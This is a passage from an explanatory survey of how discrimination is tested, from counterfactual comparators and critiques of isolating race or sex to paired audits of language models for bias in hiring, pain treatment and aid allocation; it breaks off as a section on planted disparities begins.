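About 1,830 of the applicants are non-white women. Alvarez and Ruggieri test for discrimination against them in two ways. Multiple discrimination requires a difference in each of two separate tests, one for race and one for sex. The test for intersectional discrimination compares non-white women, as one group, with everyone else. They write that the law recognises only multiple discrimination, and that legal scholars since Kimberlé Crenshaw in 1989 have worried that this leaves some victims without a claim.

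Suppose a non-white woman falls five points short of admission, and her race and sex have each lowered her score by three points. She would still be two points short if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but she would get in if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately therefore finds no discrimination, even though their combined effect kept her out.

With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual method found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination, while the ordinary method found 5 and 14. All the intersectional cases are statistically significant, but only four of the multiple cases are, and the counterfactual method found all four. The researchers had expected multiple discrimination to be more common, and they describe the result as the first evidence for the scholars' concern.

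The averages for the cases that only the intersectional test found suggest a less dramatic explanation:

| Test | Refused in the complainant's group | Refused in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 96% | 94% |
| Race only | 93% | 23% |
| Both together | 93% | 1% |

Race alone accounts for most of the difference, so many of these women could presumably have brought an ordinary race claim. They fail the test for multiple discrimination because it also requires a separate difference for sex, and there is almost none. Alvarez and Ruggieri give a similar explanation and add that lawyers tend to advise complainants to rely on the stronger ground. The fall from 23 to 1 per cent is better evidence that the combination matters, although the comparison group in the last row mixes white men, white women and non-white men.

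### Two models, one set of data

The counterfactual test is only as good as its equations, and data cannot fully test them. Suppose half of the men in a file earn $50,000 and half earn $60,000, while half of the women earn $40,000 and half earn $50,000. At least two causal models fit these figures perfectly:

| Model | Woman on $40,000, as a man | Woman on $50,000, as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman loses $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
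| Half of the women lose $20,000, the rest nothing | $60,000 | $50,000 |

If a bank requires a salary of $55,000, the first model implies that the better-paid women were denied loans because of their sex, and the second implies that the worse-paid women were. Under both models, half of the women lost a loan because of their sex. An individual complainant needs to know only whether she is in that half, which depends on which model is correct. Even an experiment that somehow assigned sex at random could not show this, because both models would produce the same two distributions of salaries.

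In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and write that whatever survives testing should count as provisional conjecture. They mention related work that enforces approximate fairness under several competing models at once. A tester could similarly run the test under every plausible model and report only the women flagged under all of them, though in this example there would be none.

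Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that the model is a view of the problem agreed on by experts and the people concerned, and that whether it is the ground truth is a secondary question. This may work when a company audits its own software, but in a lawsuit, a bank seems to have little reason to agree to equations that show it discriminated. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that several models may fit the same data, and leave testing with more than one model to future work.

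### More cases, and whether they are the right ones

Alvarez and Ruggieri's results on the loan data show that the choice of comparator matters. They say the results validate the counterfactual test, but a test that lowers the threshold for women by 43,500 points is bound to flag more of them, and doubling the assumed penalties would extend it to women with scores as low as 138,000. The complainant's expert therefore has a reason to assume large penalties, and the bank's expert to assume small ones.

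Whether a flagged case is correct also depends on the question being asked. No woman in the loan data suffered direct discrimination, so the 55 and the 288 flagged cases are all wrong as findings of direct discrimination. If the question is who would have got a loan as a man, the researchers' equations give the answer and the counterfactual test comes clearly closer to it, but nobody has those equations for real applicants.

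The researchers concede that testing for bias in a setting already known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". They answer that the result also depends on how heavily the classifier relies on the attributes that sex or race has affected, so the test does not flag people automatically. They also stress that a flagged case is only initial evidence of discrimination, which the decision-maker can rebut.

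A bank would probably reply that it lends to the woman who earns $90,000, and that she will have to repay the loan from that salary, not from the $105,000 she might have earned. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that this defence could succeed, but they think the test would still be worthwhile because it would show that salary and balance are not neutral facts about an applicant.

They designed the method for indirect discrimination in EU law, partly because a decision-maker can be liable without intending to discriminate, and partly because many classifiers may not use protected attributes. But an indirect claim usually rests on figures for whole groups. Black and colleagues point out that such a claim does not require a causal link to the protected attribute, so a test based on counterfactual fairness can miss discrimination the law would recognise. A woman could challenge the bank's rule by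 citing the approval rates of 39 and 61 per cent, without a causal model, and the bank would offer the same justification. The counterfactual adds an estimate of whether she herself would have got the loan, which the data cannot confirm.

The parties may also agree that the bank is responsible for some effects of sex but not others. *Counterfactual Fairness* includes a variant for this case, which changes only the attributes on paths that someone has judged unfair. Suppose a court lets the bank rely on salary but not on the direct penalty to women's balances. The woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $25,000 keeps her salary, and her balance rises by $1,200 to $26,200. Her score is then 221,000, and the bank still refuses her. Her claim succeeds only if the court also adjusts her salary.

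## Whether a protected attribute can be changed on its own

Both kinds of comparator in the previous section depend on switching one person's sex or race, and they differ only in whether the rest of the record changes too. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the switch itself. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper from a shop and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification. The sketch gets round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race by changing how he looks, but Kohler-Hausmann's objection is theoretical. She argues that there is no such thing as the effect of race alone, so no test can measure it, however well designed.

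The argument runs as follows:

1. A paired test isolates the effect of race only if its two applicants differ in race and in nothing else that matters.
2. Race is not a trait like skin colour. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories, and being Black or white in America means having a position in that order, with the meanings other people attach to it.
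3. A tester can change only a sign of race, such as a name or a face. If the sign had no social meaning, changing it would no more change the applicant's race than adding freckles would. If it does have that meaning, it also affects what an employer makes of the applicant's school, address and experience.
4. The two applicants therefore either do not differ in race or differ in much else as well.

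Lawyers and computer scientists often take the first step for granted. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, supports his account of discrimination with a court ruling in which the question is what the employer would have done if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The second step is the constructivist theory of race, which Kohler-Hausmann says most academics and judges claim to accept. People who think race is a biological trait can reject that theory, but she argues that they cannot then explain why race should matter more in law than freckles.

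Kohler-Hausmann also concludes that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges, like "cowardly". To call a decision discriminatory is to say that it draws on a system of inequality in a way that is wrong, and a difference in outcomes alone cannot establish that. In a lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, the plaintiffs' expert described an Asian-American applicant with a 25 per cent chance of admission, and calculated that the chance would be over 36 per cent if Harvard treated the applicant as white and over 95 per cent if it treated the applicant as African-American. Kohler-Hausmann points out that people can accept such figures and still disagree about whether the university did anything wrong.

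### Two identical diplomas

Suppose a researcher wants a Black applicant and a white applicant to appear equally well educated, and lists a high-school diploma on both résumés. American cities segregated their schools and neglected the ones that Black children attended, so an employer may assume that the white applicant went to a better school. The two lines are identical, but the employer learns different things from them. Kohler-Hausmann considers several ways to correct this, each of which causes a new problem:

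| Correction | New problem |
|---|---|
| Give both applicants a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school | The employer may suspect that the Black applicant benefited from affirmative action |
| Give both a diploma from a racially integrated school | Few such schools may exist, and pupils may be separated within them |
| Add a score from an aptitude test | The tests measure abilities that people develop in unequal surroundings |

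A researcher can defend any of these choices, but only by appealing to how race works in that city and what an employer may fairly consider.

An economist might answer that an employer who marks down the Black applicant's diploma is engaging in statistical discrimination, and that the test should detect it. That seems correct, but it means the test measures everything the employer inferred from the name, including guesses about schooling. Naming the same good school on both résumés would remove some of those guesses and might shrink the gap. Whether the researcher should remove them depends on whether it is fair to judge applicants by the schools others in their group attended, which an experiment can't settle.

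In her simpler example for sex, a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. The testers match on clothing, but a skirt means something different on a man. The result is evidence of sex discrimination only if employers should not expect men and women to dress differently.

Kohler-Hausmann does not want researchers to abandon such tests. She writes that they "certainly can produce evidence of discrimination", because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race.

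### Sex in a causal graph

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the objection to causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). These models assume modularity, meaning that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that can be altered without disturbing the others. In the graph for Berkeley's graduate admissions, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, one imagines everyone applying to the same department and then switches the sex on the application forms.

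They compare this with religion. If a graph had an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday", modularity would imply that all Catholics could attend Saturday services at a temple instead, while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this relation constitutive, like the relation between a water molecule and its atoms. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is likewise part of what sex means as a social status, so a graph that draws it as an effect of sex is mistaken.

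They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also widely thought unsuited to mathematics, and grew up being told so, the same rejection would be a different kind of wrong. The direct arrow from sex to admission matters morally because of the other arrows, so they see little point in studying it as though the others could be removed.

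This argument is stronger against imagined societies than against imagined individuals. If as many women as men applied to mathematics departments, sex might well mean something different, and it is hard to know how admissions officers would behave. A single woman applying to a mathematics department doesn't change what sex means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and situation testing makes only individual changes like this. Their argument still affects what a match means. A woman and a man who both apply for mathematics have made the same choice, but hers is less common, and an admissions officer may infer more from it.

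They suggest diagrams that show what makes up a social category as well as what it causes, but they do not explain how a tester would calculate anything from them.

### What a decision-maker perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the same problem arises if a tester changes only what the decision-maker believes about the applicant. They defend a thick view, on which perceiving someone's race brings in a set of expectations that affect how one understands everything else about the person. On a thin view, perceiving race is noticing skin colour or ancestry.

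Suppose a woman in a society that believes in witches moves her lips and waves a stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, onlookers see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise, they see a woman talking to herself. An anthropologist who changes only the hat and warts therefore also changes what action the onlookers think they are seeing. Psychological research has found a similar effect for race, with people more likely to regard a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

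A 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files listed the same charges, number of previous arrests and other such details. The researchers concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the same number of arrests may not mean the same thing for Black and white people. If the police arrest Black residents twice as often as white residents for the same conduct, a white man with two arrests has, on average, done about twice as much of it as a Black man with two arrests.

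A prosecutor who takes the arrests at face value will charge both men or neither and pass a paired test, while one who adjusts for biased policing may charge only the white man and appear to discriminate against white people. Which of them treats the men equally depends on whether prosecutors should adjust for biased policing. The second prosecutor is openly using race, which may be as hard to defend in court as the corrected insurance formula in the previous section.

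Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided. They argue that a valid test needs a theory of what race is, to establish what else changes when race changes, and a view of what fair treatment requires, to decide which of those differences to remove. Research can partly inform the theory of race, for example by studying what people infer from a name, but the view of fairness is a moral or legal judgement.

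Researchers often rely on unstated assumptions about what perceiving race involves and what should count as discrimination. Those who match people on criminal record to isolate "race" may do so for either of two reasons, and their numbers would be the same. They may assume that seeing someone as Black involves no expectations about crime, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. Or they may accept that such expectations are part of perceiving race but decide that acting on them should not count as discrimination.

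How much this applies to a classifier depends on how it combines its inputs. The points program adds a flat bonus for men, so a degree is worth the same to everyone. The later program gives a woman more credit than a man for the same ten years of experience. A flip test will detect the difference between men and women in either program, but it can't show whether an employer may count a year of experience differently for each.

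### Changing the decision-maker's belief

The most common reply to Kohler-Hausmann comes from an approach that predates her article. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose that researchers study perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, who receives a signal that the applicant belongs to one group or the other. On this view, a test does not have to change the applicant's race. We only have to imagine a shopkeeper who takes Eddie Murphy for white, not a white Eddie Murphy who has led the same life.

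The approach also fixes when the change happens. A researcher can match on anything settled before the decision-maker learned the applicant's race, but not on anything that came afterwards, because that knowledge may have caused it. In a case Kohler-Hausmann describes, an expert for the US Justice Department had analysed 20,059 traffic stops by a sheriff's office in North Carolina. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for things like how drivers behaved towards the officers. But the officers had already seen the drivers when this behaviour occurred. If a driver was curt because the officer was hostile, adjusting for the driver's manner would hide part of the discrimination.

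The timing is simple for a classifier, because it receives the whole record at once. But the approach fails for police patrols, because the commanders who assign officers to a neighbourhood already know who lives there.

Greiner and Rubin's reply doesn't settle what the signal conveys. A name, a photograph and a ticked box may all indicate that an applicant is Black but suggest different things about the person. On the thick view, each will also change how the decision-maker reads the rest of the file. But the effect of giving a decision-maker a particular signal is still well defined, however many inferences the decision-maker draws from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves write it as the difference between two outcomes, with new notation to show that race affects the meaning of the other entries. A test can find this effect, and the remaining disagreement is about what to call it and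 which parts of it to subtract.

The approach also excludes earlier injustice. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". It is reasonable to exonerate an employer who has just met the applicant, but less reasonable if the employer's own past decisions shaped the applicant's record.

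### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree with Kohler-Hausmann that race is a social construction, but they argue that it consists of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary separately. They propose two kinds of study. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as a correspondence test does. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. For example, a tester could send the same résumé under one distinctively Black name with two different addresses. Any difference in responses would measure the effect of the address, and the tester wouldn't have to claim that it was the effect of race.

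Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes each element would have the same effect outside the bundle. A tester can partly check that assumption. Suppose a program invites applicants with at least 50 points, and a résumé with a white name and an address in a white neighbourhood scores 55. A Black name costs 2 points, an address in a Black neighbourhood costs 1, and the two together cost 10:

| Name | Neighbourhood | Score | Decision |
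|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 55 | Interview |
| Black | White | 53 | Interview |
| White | Black | 54 | Interview |
| Black | Black | 45 | Rejected |

The rejection appears only when both elements are changed together. But each additional element doubles the number of versions to test, and any list of elements is likely to be incomplete.

Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses Sen and Wasow's approach but doubts that it manipulates race itself. He suggests that researchers instead manipulate the conditions under which people encounter and understand race. That may be enough for a complaint against an employer, which concerns the employer's reaction, but it would not be enough for a study of how race affects a person's life. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* goes further and recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because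 race often violates the conditions for inferring causation.

### Keeping the counterfactual and adjusting the record

Alvarez and Ruggieri propose their adjusted comparator in response to Kohler-Hausmann. They agree with her that race and sex shape the rest of a record, but they deny that this makes counterfactual reasoning useless, and they object that she offers no alternative. Kohler-Hausmann warns readers not to expect a new method, and she thinks a political philosophy of what justice requires must come first.

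Measuring effects along chosen paths in a causal graph is a similar compromise, since it can count some of race's effect on a person's education or income. According to another essay in Phenomenal World (2019), this method still begins by switching race between Black and white at the top of the graph.

To construct the adjusted comparator, the previous section estimated what a woman would have earned as a man by holding her unobserved factors fixed, which assumes that her sex had not affected them. This is easy to imagine if sex only lowers her salary by $15,000. Kohler-Hausmann thinks it is meaningless to talk about a white Eddie Murphy, because living as a Black man in America formed every aspect of him. If she is right, there is nothing about him left to hold fixed, and the equations describe a different man. A flip test is less affected by this problem because it does not have to describe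 how the person's life would have been different.

### When a court wants a real comparator

American lawyers make the more practical complaint that claimants often cannot find a comparator. Goldberg (2011), in *Discrimination by Comparison*, writes that courts adopted the comparator as a rule of thumb for inferring an employer's motive but now often treat it as part of the definition of discrimination. In a mobile economy based on specialised knowledge, few employees have a colleague whose position is similar enough for comparison. Wendy Norville, a Black nurse, alleged that her hospital had refused to accommodate her disability after accommodating two disabled white nurses. She lost that claim because she did not persuade the court that the other nurses had worked under the same standards and behaved similarly. In another case Goldberg cites, the trial court rejected 24 proposed comparators.

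People in several protected groups have the most difficulty finding someone to compare themselves with. A Black woman could compare herself with a white man, who shares neither characteristic with her, or with a white woman or a Black man, who shares one. There may be so few Black women at her workplace that a court attributes her treatment to her own quirks. Goldberg cites research showing that people who bring claims based on more than one protected characteristic lose disproportionately often.

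Courts have also recognised discrimination where there was no comparator. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a stereotyping case, the Supreme Court acknowledged a finding that no comparators existed but still held that an accounting firm had discriminated against Ann Hopkins by denying her a partnership. In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), the Court unanimously accepted that sexual harassment could be discrimination in a workplace with only men. If a comparator were essential, an employer could escape liability by abusing everyone equally.

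Goldberg would rather have courts look at the context, as they do in harassment cases, or use the hypothetical comparator that European law allows. A synthetic pair provides a hypothetical comparator that a tester can submit to the decision-maker, without having to find a real colleague in the same position. If a classifier rejects a Black woman, the tester can resubmit her record as a white woman's, a Black man's and a white man's. If all three get an interview, the classifier penalises the combination of her race and sex.

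This supplies the missing comparator in many complaints about software, but someone still has to decide whether the record means the same thing in all four versions. Some records have no sensible counterpart, and Goldberg includes pregnancy among the cases with no comparator.

### What a pair can show on each view

Suppose a program invites an applicant called Emily to an interview and rejects the same résumé under the name Lakisha. What the tester can claim depends on the view of race behind the test:

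| View | What the tester can claim | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| The test varies perceived membership | A signal that the applicant was Black changed the decision | Whether the name also signalled something else, such as social class |
| Race is a bundle of elements | This name changed the decision | Whether other elements, alone or together, would change it too |
| The comparator needs adjusting | The program treated this record worse under a Black name | What the record would have been if the applicant had been white |
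| Race is not separable | Two applicants who deserved the same treatment did not get it | Why these credentials entitle them to the same treatment |

On all four views, the employer has something to explain when the program's decisions on the two versions differ. The views disagree more when the program rejects both. A researcher who studies perceptions will conclude that the name made no difference to the decision on this résumé. Alvarez and Ruggieri would ask whether the applicant would have had a better résumé if she had been white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask whether it was fair to read the two versions the same way, as with the two men who had two arrests each. An employer who offers matching decisions as proof of fairness is assuming that equal records deserve equal treatment, which is the point in dispute.

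## Paired tests of language models

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to a written request called a prompt. An employer can give one a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant, which uses the model as a classifier like those in earlier sections. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

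A résumé rarely states the applicant's race, so the tester has to convey it through a cue, usually a name. The tester also has to write the question and choose the form of the answer, such as a score, a yes or no, or a ranking of several applicants. Each of these choices can change the result. The points program from earlier sections raised neither problem, because it had an entry for sex and could be queried in only one way.

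Many models also give different answers to the same prompt. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests more than once. A model they ran themselves, with random variation switched off, returned the same score 97.3 per cent of the time, but Anthropic's Haiku, a hosted model, did so only 34.8 per cent of the time. A discordant pair from a model that varies like this may be noise, so the tester has to measure how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

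### What a name conveys

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they associated with the 30 names in their test. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3 per cent of ratings. But they also associated the Black names with lower social status in 56 per cent of ratings, which they never did for white names. In 95 per cent of ratings, they took the Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad. If a model scores Emily Walsh above Lakisha Washington, it may be responding to class as well as race, and a low score for Guadalupe Hernandez may reflect an association with migration.

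Names also suggest age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) reports 300,000 responses from six models that had to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. A tester who pairs an old-fashioned white name with a recent Black one will therefore measure the effect of age as well as race.

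Choosing better names does not easily remove the class signal. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by Gaddis showing that people associate a name less strongly with a race if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. Black names that sound higher-status therefore convey race less clearly.

An association does not show that a decision would change. If a model links a surname with an elite university, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats this as evidence only that the model associates the name with status. The tester still has to run the decision with a different name to see whether the outcome changes.

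### Different cues for the same group

A tester could avoid names by stating the person's race or writing in a dialect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) examined whether such cues give the same results. They took about 14,400 requests for advice on health, pay and the law, in which the user's race and gender should make no difference, and added four kinds of cue: an opening note of the user's name, an opening note of the user's race or gender, an earlier conversation from a member of the demographic group, and a rewording of the request in African American Vernacular English. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to three models.

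For each request, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. They then calculated how closely two cues for the same race agreed about which answers moved, and in which direction. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfectly matching pattern:

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
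| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | About 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the group. The patterns for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but the patterns for users of the same race had a correlation of only 0.66 when the kind of cue differed.

The conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue showed a clear bias towards Black users and another showed a clear bias towards white users. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of the cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

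One reason is that the models often did not connect the cue with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify the user as Black, white or unknown, it answered "Black" in 99.3 per cent of cases where the prompt said the user was Black. When the cue was a name, it answered "Black" in only 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of cases, depending on the list of names. A null result from a name test may therefore be partly because the names were too weak a signal of race.

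This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models, OLMo 2, never classified a dialect speaker as Black but changed its answers in response to dialect more than either of the others. The rewritten sentences themselves probably affected its answers. The dialect comparison is also uneven. The researchers compared dialect with standard English that carried no cue at all, and a dialect version changes the request as well as the apparent speaker. As with the women's college in an earlier section, the tester can more easily show that the dialect made a difference than that race did.

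The clearest way to signal a candidate's group is to state it, but few résumés do. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated candidates' gender and race in tests of six small models and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Women got lower recommendation scores when the advertisement used words such as "competitive". Scores for non-white candidates fell when it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The stated label was the main cause, so the same advertisements might have less effect on candidates identified only by name. In the main gender comparison, the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the kind of job may account for some of the difference.

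### Cues that arrive at different times

Researchers sometimes add a second cue to rule out a guess the decision-maker might make from the first. In one well-known design, they email American legislators under Black or white names and always say that the sender supports the legislator's party. If replies still differ by name, the legislators apparently weren't just guessing the sender's party from it. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, point out that this reasoning is flawed because legislators see the name in the inbox but see the party only after opening the email.

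Suppose that, of 100 legislators, 60 open the email whatever the name, 20 open it only if the name is white, and 20 never open it. Everyone who opens it replies, so white senders get 80 replies and Black senders get 60. The 20-point gap looks like discrimination despite a shared party, but it comes entirely from the 20 legislators who ignore the Black sender without learning the party, which they may have guessed wrongly. The 60 who would see both the name and the party in either case treat the senders alike.

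The researchers want the average effect of a Black name among legislators who would open either email, τ_A. The ordinary comparison differs from it by

(π_A − 1)τ_A + π_W τ_W + π_B τ_B,

where the π terms are the shares of legislators who open either email (A), only a white sender's (W) or only a Black sender's (B), and the τ terms are the effects in those groups. The first term shows that unopened emails distort the result even if nobody discriminates when opening them. If 60 per cent open either email, the rest open neither, and the true gap among those who open is 20 points, the comparison will show only 12.

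Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos suggest putting the party in the subject line, so that recipients see both cues at the same time. Researchers can also put all the cues, including race, in the body of the email, so that recipients have no reason to discriminate before they open it.

A language model that receives a whole résumé in one prompt gets every cue at once. The problem could return if the model chooses which applicants' files to open from a list of names, because it might skip a file based on a guess from the name and never see the qualifications that could have counteracted that guess.

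### Fourteen models and the same résumés

The largest of the 2026 résumé audits follows the design of Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with large employers. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each of 14 models saw one candidate at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

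| Release | Models | Gap in the rate of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| 2024 or later | Nine models | 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| 2024 or later | Four models | No significant gap |

Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The gender results, from 13 models, are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

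Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that the further training companies use to adjust a model's behaviour caused it, but they did not test this. The later models clearly don't share the old preference for white names, but only one model represents the earlier generation. The gap also didn't move steadily in one direction, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and its newer GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap.

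How often the name changed the decision matters more for an individual applicant. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The size of the gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and about 1,460 the white one. Even the later model with the fewest discordant pairs had 547. Some of these differences may be run-to-run variation, since setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't always make it deterministic.

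Morla and colleagues also found a small preference in the newer direction. They gave each profile six names, one for each combination of gender and white, Black or Hispanic identity, and collected 7,909 decisions from four models on hiring, loans and medical triage. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a significant difference after correction, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. The test shows that the groups differed but not which group was responsible. With five names per group, an unusual name could also have contributed to the difference.

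An earlier draft of that paper wrongly reported a substantial disparity. The researchers had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. Noise alone usually makes the first gap larger. If the noise is normally distributed, the first gap is on average about 2.25 times the second. The researchers had found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as bias.

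### Pain and opioids

American studies have found that clinicians give minority patients less treatment for pain than they give white patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. They presented each case with eight identities (four races by two sexes), which the prompt either stated or conveyed through a name. They compared the results for each identity with those for a white man with the same case.

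The first study tested four models on six cases. A larger study tested 17 models in 24 configurations on those six cases and on 50 more that a clinician had written for an existing dataset. None of the larger study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences in the pain rating were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. On the 50 cases, most differences in how often the models offered an opioid were demonstrably below ten percentage points.

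Six comparisons were significant after a less strict correction within each model. All six involved stated race and favoured Black patients, whom the models gave a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully to an explicit mention of race.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the white male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses and another in 93 per cent. Even two copies of the same model, running on different systems and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended it.

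Two details of the study show how easily an audit can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so the pilot could not have found bias in how those models assess pain. Later, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men. Most of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points above his but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a general bias in favour of every other group.

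Equal treatment in these decisions doesn't rule out stereotyping in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found the stereotyping its title describes when 19 models annotated pairs of short biographies that differed only in the name.

### Scores, rankings and shares of money

Audits from 2023 to 2025 reached different conclusions about the direction of bias, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight. Two found a preference for women and minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. In one, the same models favored women's names when choosing among candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when considering one person at a time.

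Lukk suspected that the form of the question explained such conflicts, and tested 14 models on 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also did slightly better than white ones. When the models ranked several appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white ones and Black claimants about level with white ones.

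The models also had to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for names that indicated different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the appeals also contained different stories, it divided the money equally in only 2 per cent of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores which group each model favoured. Chance differences therefore can't cancel out, and they can be larger when the stories differ.

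### Testing the reversal in other fields

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 AgentFairBench profiles per field, 40 names from Lukk's study and five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests.

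It made 36 planned comparisons, covering three fields, three question formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's. None was significant after correction. In hiring, the share of yes answers was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names, with an interval for the difference from −0.5 to 0.2.

The main test, which the researchers fixed in advance, compared the results for Black names in hiring under rating and ranking. It found almost no difference, but the interval was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. They therefore rely more on equivalence tests, which ask whether the data exclude an effect of a given size. They took Lukk's largest results as the sizes to exclude:

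| Field | Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Ranking penalty of 0.067 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Excluded | Excluded, after extra tests |
| Lending | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Triage | Excluded | Not excluded |

The researchers report the extra hiring tests separately because they decided to run them after seeing their first estimate. With the extra data, any ranking penalty for Black names in hiring is at most 0.052 positions. But Lukk's penalty of 0.067 applied to Asian names, so ruling out a penalty that large for Black names does not quite settle the question.

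A smaller rating advantage for Black names may be real. They scored 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and neither interval included zero before correction. The direction is the same as in Lukk's study and in most of Gao and colleagues' later models.

### Planted differences

To check that their analysis could find a difference if there was one, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tried to recover them:

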